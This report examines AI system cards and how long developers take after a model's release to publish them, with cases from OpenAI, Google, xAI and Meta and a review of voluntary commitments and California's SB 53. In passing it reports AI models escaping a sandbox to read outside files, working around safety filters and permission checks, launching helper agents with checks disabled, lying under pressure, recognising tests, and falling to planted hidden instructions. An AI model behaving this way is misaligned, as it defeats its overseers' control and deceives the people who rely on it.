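# Publishing AI system cards after release rather than at launch

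## What is a system card, and what is it for?

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model, what risks it found, where the model fails and what safeguards are in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), publish such reports under different names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, explains that "model card" is the older term and strictly refers to the trained model alone, whereas a system also includes the filters, tools and interface around it. In practice, companies write about both under either title, so "system card" can refer to all of these reports.

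### From two pages to three hundred

The original proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), was for something much smaller. It asked developers to release a record of one to two pages with their models, partly because faults were being discovered too late. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face-detection products only after companies had put the products to use and the people they failed had spoken up. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that such systems could not detect her face. Someone choosing a model had no way to learn about such faults beforehand.

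The template had nine headings, including basic details, intended use, test data, results and caveats. Its main requirement was that developers report accuracy separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex. The two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments. The template had no heading for weapons or for a model that evades its operators. Such headings would have made little sense for programs that did one narrow thing.

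Meta moved the focus from the model to the product. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* dates Meta's first public system cards to 2022, including an early one on how Instagram ranks its feed. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model on its own to an engine without a car. A developer who adds a filter or lets the model send email changes what can go wrong, even if the model stays the same.

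Since then the documents have grown much longer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 recent model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words each. According to one review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 card for those models is 319 pages long.

The growth has not produced a common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a public library of models. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. Google currently divides the material between a model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers misuse, loss of control and outside testing.

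### Inside one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is a good example of a modern system card and is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same trained model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

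About forty pages near the end resemble a product sheet, with scores for coding, mathematics, office work, healthcare and other uses. Most of the rest covers what could go wrong, and much of that depends on danger thresholds. These are levels of harmful ability that the company defines in advance in its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

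Anthropic used automated tests and trials by people to place Mythos 5.1 on this scale. On a test of virology knowledge that includes images, the model scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treats as notable. Biology experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model were less impressed. They gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Reviewers also found errors of scale and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that it should treat the model as having CB-1 abilities but that the model fell short of CB-2.

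The verdict is therefore a matter of judgement that no score can settle. It matters in practice because the threshold determines the safeguards. For CB-1, these include classifiers (programs that monitor exchanges in real time and block dangerous ones), limits on who can have exemptions, rewards for reporting ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, but outside testers supplied some of the evidence. METR, a group of AI safety researchers, produced findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remains low. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported this incident, though it rated the severity as low.

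The card also covers known failures in some detail. Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

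Other companies use different scales for the same purpose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in the card for its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra, the larger model, High for AI self-improvement, but did not give Sol that rating.

### From training to general availability

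Testing for a system card starts well before the model is finished. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests several of them. Anthropic says it bases its final risk assessment on the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some tests need a variant without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Several biology scores in the September card therefore come from an earlier snapshot than the one customers received.

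A company may then use the model internally before giving anyone else access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. OpenAI used what it learned during that period to shape the safeguards for the public version.

The company then decides internally whether to release the model, based on the test results and the safeguards it has ready. After that, access often widens in steps. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. A model of the same class reached the general public in June, with new safeguards. OpenAI instead described Astra's cybersecurity risks before launch, in a post titled *Path to Astra*. It promised the remaining information in a system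 card at launch and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

Companies release many models first as previews, with labels such as "experimental" or "beta". General availability is the later stage at which the company calls the model finished and supports it for ordinary commercial use. Some models never reach that stage. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's cards, Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model.

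The label a company gives a release stage affects whether its system card counts as late. A company that counts from general availability can call a card punctual even if the public had been using the model for weeks. People can rely on a model or misuse it from the first day they have access, so the sensible meaning of "release" is that day, whatever the company calls the stage. The publication gap is the number of days from release to the first system card. By this definition, Claude Mythos Preview was not a release, despite its name, because the public could not use it.

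### Why a late card does not prove late testing

Testing a model, deciding to release it, writing the card and publishing the card are separate steps. Outsiders can see the dates of release and publication, but rarely any others. GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial exception, because SecureBio, which tests models for their usefulness in biological misuse, gives the dates of one outside evaluation in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The release-day entry below also uses the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

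| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to pre-release versions |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model and publishes the system card |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its own account |

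The early findings changed the model. SecureBio asked a version with the biology classifiers switched off for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and it refused only 2.1% of the requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. (The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.)

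SecureBio finished its testing four days before the release but published its account fifteen days after it, so the publication date alone would wrongly suggest that the testing took place after launch. Similarly, a company's own card that appears a month late may or may not describe tests completed before the public had access. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records that outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, worked from early March until late June, both before and after the model's release in May 2024.

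A late card is therefore weak evidence of late testing. But until the card is published, outsiders can't tell a company that tested thoroughly and hasn't written up the results from one that skipped the tests, unless the company or an outside tester publishes something else. Even after the card is published, they can tell whether testing came before release only if the company says when it ran the tests and on which version.

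Writing a system card also takes time. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation requires engineers, safety staff and communications staff, who usually work separately, to coordinate. But a company can evidently publish on launch day without a final text, and revise it later. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and two days later corrected errors, including figures that carried the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card three times in its first month. One revision replaced scores on a health test that OpenAI had misconfigured, and others added appendices on further models and a new product.

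These revisions make it harder to measure the time between a model's release and its card's publication. Google DeepMind's index has a single column for the date a card was "published or updated", and the dated entries are all marked "updated". Readers cannot tell from the index alone when a card was first published.

### Four uses of a card

People outside the company use a system card mainly to decide whether and how to use the model, to check the decision to release it, to hold the company to account later, and to learn from its research.

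The first use is closest to the 2018 proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted organisations to consult a card before adopting a model, and software developers to consult it while designing products that use one. Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard the section on limitations as perhaps the most practical part, since a business that knows where a system tends to err can add a filter or have an employee check the output before anyone acts on it. For example, according to the September Claude card, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did when asked factual questions without access to sources, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A company that uses Mythos 5 to answer customers' questions would want to know that before switching.

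Checking the release decision takes a different sort of reader. An outsider who has the thresholds, the results and the company's reasoning can check whether the decision follows from them. For example, they can ask whether invented dose figures are a good enough reason to place a model below CB-2 when it far outscores experts on a virology test. Few people have time to do this. Campsie and colleagues observe that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews cards in great detail, often produces book-length analyses. His review of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), came out four days after the launch, and much of the public relies on readers like him to find what matters.

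Accountability also depends on the routine parts of a card. Mowshowitz skips much of what looks as expected, but remarks that it has to be there in case something goes wrong. If a model later causes harm, a regulator, a court or a journalist can compare what the company knew and promised at the time with what it did. Mitchell and colleagues also thought that people affected by a model might use its card to pursue remedies. Some of these people will never have used the model themselves. An old version of a card can matter more to all these readers than the current one, which is a reason to keep a dated change log.

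Finally, system cards have a scientific use, because other researchers can borrow the tests they describe, find fault with them, or learn which ones to stop trusting. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Stephen Turner picks out several tests that he had not seen before. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have read the answers. Anthropic, for its part, intends to drop the DNA-screening test from future cards because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

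## Which models were released before their system cards, and how long was the gap?

Companies sometimes leave a model's release date or its system card's publication date unclear. The table below counts a model as released even if only customers on the most expensive plan could use it, and uses the date on the earliest known card as the publication date. It also includes some models with same-day cards for comparison.

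| Model | Release | First system card | Gap in days | What the company said about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Outside testing ran until late June |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | It did more testing before widening access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | A card was "forthcoming" |
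| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | No card | The model was not a frontier model |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | No reply to reporters |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unknown | The model was already public |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 | No explanation in its launch posts |
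| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | Not applicable |

Because companies revise cards and edit web pages, some of these gaps could be off by a few days.

### OpenAI: GPT-4o, deep research and GPT-4.1

GPT-4o has the longest gap in the table. Outside testing continued for about six weeks after its release, and OpenAI published the card roughly six weeks after that testing ended. Unfinished testing can therefore account for only about half of the delay.

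OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes a report on what it finds, 23 days before publishing the *Deep research System Card* (2025). At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. OpenAI began offering it on the $20 plan the same day the card came out, according to Willison (2025).

In the card, OpenAI says it carried out safety tests, risk evaluations and governance reviews before Pro customers had access. It then tested some risks further, with people and with automated tools, before it widened the release. The further testing explains why customers on the $20 plan had to wait for the tool, but not why Pro customers had to wait to read about tests OpenAI had already done. The card was on time if the gap is counted from the wider launch, but late if it is counted from 2 February, when anyone willing to pay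 $200 could use the tool.

Pro customers had been using deep research for more than three weeks when OpenAI published its system card. OpenAI rated the tool Medium in all four of its risk categories (weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy), the highest rating at which its policy then allowed release. Willison singled out OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

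GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, has no gap to measure because OpenAI said it did not plan to publish a card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in the Fortune magazine article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models the same week and did publish a safety report for them.

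This argument is weak because OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A model that is weaker than its developer's best can still be more dangerous than the last model for which the public has comparable results.

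### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model. It promoted the model as its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no card.

Fortune asked Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, about this. On 2 April a spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release, including through "assurance evaluations", which are safety checks by staff outside the development team, and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later. Google had also not answered their questions about whether the UK or US government institutes that test AI models had examined this one, although the UK institute had tested earlier Gemini models.

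Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan described it as six pages long, though a few lines run onto a seventh. A table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of rival models took up a full page. The safety results were mainly five automated measures, each given as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. For example, the new model broke content rules 3.6% less often when answering text prompts. Google named excessive refusals and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations.

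The card listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the kinds of evaluation carried out before release, but it gave no scores, verdicts or other results on dangerous capabilities. Google promised separate reports on these capabilities, "including one coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before release, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all Google users had the model. Google rejected any suggestion that it had broken its promises. It told Kahn and Nolan that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. By then people could already use the model through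 two of Google's services, with some limits, and Google was making it widely available to US college students. (Whether calling a model "only a preview" justifies a delay is a separate question.)

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) included the missing results by 9 May, 45 days after the model's release. They covered weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and deceptive behaviour. Google concluded that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards.

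However, it had reached an early-warning threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels. Google sets these thresholds well below the critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In one set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, because it thought a later model might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future.

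The May version also helps explain how Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without new results to show. Google's framework does not require a complete set of danger tests on every model. If one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. Those earlier tests gave Google grounds for the release, which is a third possible explanation besides the two that Bankston suggested.

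Google never made clear when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself for dangerous capabilities. In the April version of the card, it wrote that its evaluations took place "prior to release" and included the framework tests among them. In the May version, it removed "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the framework tests to a separate section. These changes could just be editing, but neither version dates the tests, so readers of the late card cannot tell whether the cybersecurity warning existed on 25 March.

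Google also recalculated some results for the March model, replacing figures in the first card within about three weeks of publishing it. That card had itself been three weeks late. The reported reduction in rule-breaking changed from 3.6% to 7.0% for text prompts and from 4.2% to 0.8% for prompts with images. The reported improvement in following instructions safely fell from 12.6% to 4.3%. Google attributed the differences to better evaluations and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

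### Why some accounts say "weeks" and others "months"

Accounts of the Gemini delay differ because they measure it to different documents. The first card came out 22 days after the model's release. A reader who thinks a safety report must include dangerous-capability results could instead count to the May version, which gives a delay of up to 45 days.

Google had said it would publish its full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers the wider family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached general availability on 17 June 2025, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. On that schedule, the public waited at least 84 days after the model's release for the full report.

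Each of these figures is defensible if the writer says which document it refers to. Google could fairly say that it published a card within weeks, while its critics, who later included a group of UK lawmakers, could fairly complain that the full account took months. The 22-day figure is the right one for comparing companies because it measures the time to the first card of any kind, although this means a very thin card counts as much as a full one.

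### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card and no promise of one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company eight days later whether a card existed or would come out. xAI did not respond.

The only information about testing came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He denied on X that the company had skipped safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He wondered publicly which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

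Meanwhile, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including ones about Israel and Palestine. They also found that when asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier version of Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged both problems, changed the model's instructions, and posted the changes online.

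xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after release. The date follows the words "last updated", so an earlier version may have existed, but none is known. The card has seven pages of text and, unlike Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it included dangerous-capability results from the start.

xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. On a test of virology lab troubleshooting, the business version of Grok 4 scored 60% and the consumer version 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols, the business version scored 47%, the consumer version 44%, and human experts 38.4%. xAI had put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low with these and other safeguards in place. It also reported that the model lied in 43% of cases on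 a test that pressures models to lie.

These results support Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run such tests, but xAI gave no dates for them, so they don't show whether it had finished by 9 July. The August card covers the versions "now available" to customers and the safeguards in place "as of this writing". xAI had already changed the model's instructions, one of its main safeguards, in July, so the card may describe a safer product than the one people first used. The card includes a test for political bias, but xAI did not mention the searches for Musk's views.

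xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) made a further correction in November. The company's earlier cards had described its test of harmful requests as covering six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but xAI had used only the English prompts. The Grok 4 card gave the share of harmful requests the model answered as 0.00. When tested in all six languages, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5%, though these figures do not show how Grok 4 would have done. Readers of the Grok 4 card had a misleading description of the test for 89 days, after 42 days with no card.

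### The record in 2026

Developers have continued to publish late cards in 2026, although the gap in the clearest case is shorter than most of the earlier ones. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on its AI website and app on 8 April. It planned to add the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses over the following weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages, is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch.

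Two Meta posts dated 8 April, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), refer to the report as though it were already out. Meta may have edited the posts after publishing the report, or an earlier version of the report may have existed. Kahn's article from launch day gives some support to the first explanation, because its safety passage relies on a Meta blog post and does not mention a separate report. Twenty days is therefore the best estimate of the gap, but it is less certain than the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro or deep research.

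According to Kahn's article, Meta said on release day that it had tested Muse Spark extensively before releasing it. Meta also said that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found in Muse Spark the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had ever seen. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Meta added that this might have affected the model's behaviour in a few tests but was not a reason to delay the release.

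Kahn also reported that the model refused 98% of requests on a benchmark of potential help with bioweapons. The 28 April report gives the same figure for a benchmark called BioTIER. At least some of the testing was therefore complete well before the report came out, and the delay held back the details more than the main results.

In the report, Meta assessed Muse Spark without safeguards as likely to reach its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. The launch post does not include this assessment; Meta wrote there only that the model fell "within safe margins" given how it was deployed. The report also includes tests in which attackers who adapted their approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also investigated evaluation awareness further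 and found that it affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities.

Meta published the evaluation report for its next release, Muse Spark 1.1, on time. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 9 July, and the report has the same date (Meta, 2026).

In between, Meta added Contemplating mode to the original model, which runs several copies of Muse Spark in parallel on a problem. This feature is harder to classify. Meta announced it on 8 April and said that it would roll out gradually, but the separate safety report (Meta, 2026) is dated 3 June. The gap was 56 days if the first users got the feature on the day of the announcement, but there was no gap if Meta held it back until the report was ready.

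It is also unclear whether xAI published the system cards for its recent models on the day of release or later. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the model as already available in the company's consumer apps but gives no release date, and the Grok 4.1 card is similar. A delay would matter to anyone who had connected Grok 4.20 to email or other private data, because in a test where attackers plant hidden instructions to hijack a model, they succeeded in 33% of attempts on Grok 4.20, compared with the 2% reported in the Grok 4 card.

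Google's index of model cards does not show when each card first appeared, so it is also hard to tell whether the Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4 models were released before their cards.

Companies usually seem to publish system cards on launch day. Nolan wrote in July 2025 that leading AI companies typically release them alongside their frontier models. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Meta did so with Muse Spark 1.1. Of the three 2026 models in the table with usable dates for both the release and the card, only Muse Spark had a late card. Three models are too few to give a rate, and the unclear cases could raise or lower the share of late cards.

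### A wider sample

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, come closest to a systematic count of early and late reporting, although they studied a different set of risks. They looked at seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

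Evaluations by groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute were left out because they deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons.

Between July and October 2025 the researchers searched developers' websites for technical reports, cards, blog posts and press releases. They collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model, and added 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. Annotators scored every report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 meant the developer reported no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result. A second annotator independently scored 390 items to check consistency.

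For developers' own reporting, the study has 1,302 entries from the time of release (87%) and 191 from afterwards (13%). These entries appear to be scores on single topics rather than whole reports, since 186 release-day reports multiplied by seven topics gives exactly 1,302.

The researchers also mark 873 of those 1,302 entries as missing, meaning the developer had published nothing on that topic at release. The other 429 have some content. All 191 later entries probably do too, given how the researchers found them. If so, about 31% of what developers reported on these topics came after release, well above the 13% for all entries.

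Reuel and colleagues found that reports published after a model's release tended to be more comprehensive than those published at release. For example, OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 to software developers without a report, and results on its fairness became available a year and a half later. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large came out about six months to a year and a half after the models did.

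The researchers call these observations preliminary because the late sample is small and patchy. Only 37 of the 248 later sources contain a developer's reporting on its own models, and 20 of those also cover other companies' models. The comparison may also be biased, because every release-day report is scored on all seven topics, including those it omits, while a later study seems to enter the data only for the topics it covers. That alone would make later reporting look fuller. A company that returns to a subject months later also usually has something specific to publish. The finding is therefore weak evidence that waiting produces a better system card.

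The study is more informative about how little companies report. Half of the release-day reports had nothing on sensitive content, the best-covered topic, and 92% had nothing on the working conditions of labellers and moderators. The three xAI models in the sample scored zero on every topic.

None of this gives the publication gap in days. Reuel and colleagues have made their data public, but they recorded only the year of each evaluation and whether it came at release or later. Nobody appears to have published a systematic dataset of release dates and first card dates. To build one, a researcher would need saved copies of companies' web pages from around each launch, since a later copy may have a new date or edited text. They would also need to include launches that nobody complained about, because the known cases come largely from reporters who noticed that a prominent model had no card.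 A smaller company's model could go without one for months before anyone checked.

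## What do company promises and the law require about timing?

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, the four companies with late cards in the table above, had all promised governments that they would report publicly on their models, but the promises had no deadline. California has had a legal deadline since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027. The European Union also has a deadline, but for a report that companies give to a regulator and mostly do not have to publish.

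### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Nine more companies signed later, though xAI was not one of them. The main promise on public reporting, as quoted by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment.

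This links each report to a release, but the companies did not promise to publish it before the release, on the same day or within any set period. The mention of fitness for deployment implies that testing comes before the release, but not that publication does.

It is also unclear which models the promise covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as any model that beat GPT-4 or Claude 2. In September 2023 the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. OpenAI could argue that neither version covered GPT-4.1, which never had a card, because the company already had stronger models. But if "current" means the frontier of July 2023, the July version did cover GPT-4.1,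 which was more capable than the models it listed.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", to be open about their risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes took part in testing. They also promised to assess risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system", but they did not say when they would publish their reports.

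A company can therefore argue that a late report keeps the promise. That is right if the promise is read literally, but the same argument would allow a company to publish its report after withdrawing the model, when nobody could use the information. A promise to report on public releases makes little sense unless the reports arrive while people are still deciding whether and how to use the models, so the promise implies a time limit, though nobody agreed on what it was. The 87-day delay for GPT-4o is harder to defend than the 20-day delay for Muse Spark, but neither company broke an explicit deadline.

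### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Within days of the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Transformer accused Google of breaking its promises. Google had described the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", so Transformer considered it clearly within the scope of the White House commitments. Google's announcement did not mention safety. Transformer also criticised OpenAI for initially offering deep research without a card, but noted that OpenAI had at least supplied some information about its safety testing when asked.

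Five months later, Fortune reported in Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter published by PauseAI, an activist group. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". By then Google had published the first card, the missing results on dangerous capabilities and a full technical report. The lawmakers objected to how late the information came and how little the first card contained, particularly about outside testing.

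They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model
- commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of all future models
- name the government agencies and other outside groups that test each model, with the exact dates of the testing

Under such a definition, Google could not have treated the March version as an experiment and held back its full report until the model was finished. The testing dates would have shown what Google knew on the day it released the model, which its late cards left unclear.

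Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told Nolan that Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

That reply leaves out when the checks took place. Google told Time magazine that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model on 25 March. Both statements can be true, but the institute's findings can't have informed the decision to release the model. Sharing it late does not clearly break the Seoul commitments, because the signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", but it does make Google's mention of the institute less reassuring about the release.

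The lawmakers' argument that Google was late depends on an implied deadline. Their argument about outside testing is stronger, because Google had promised to disclose whether outside bodies were involved, yet it did not answer when Fortune asked in the spring whether the UK institute had examined the model.

### A scorecard that leaves out timing

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team used only evidence that companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so companies got no credit for work they had not disclosed by then.

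The average score was 53% overall and 64% on the seven public reporting indicators. On public reporting, Anthropic scored 100%, Google 86%, OpenAI and Meta 71% each, and Apple 14%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations.

None of the seven indicators covers when a card was published. A card published three months after the model could earn the same points as one published at launch, as long as it existed by the end of 2024. Google's 86% score is therefore no defence against the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also came out after the cut-off.

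The researchers mainly criticized the commitments themselves, because the White House had not specified what would count as keeping them and had created no way to monitor companies. The researchers recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A publication date would be one of the easier things to specify.

### California's deadline

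California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to the launches of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public database of AI laws. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report must be easy to find on the developer's website.

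A developer must publish the report no later than launch, but does not have to give anyone time to read it first. By contrast, developers have 30 days to publish a major change to their safety framework and normally 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

#### What the report has to contain

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish some basic facts:

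- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This part of the report does not cover bias, privacy or everyday errors.

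A company could fit the required information on a few pages. A system card that includes this information counts as the transparency report, but the law does not require a system card, so a company that publishes its card late has not necessarily published its transparency report late.
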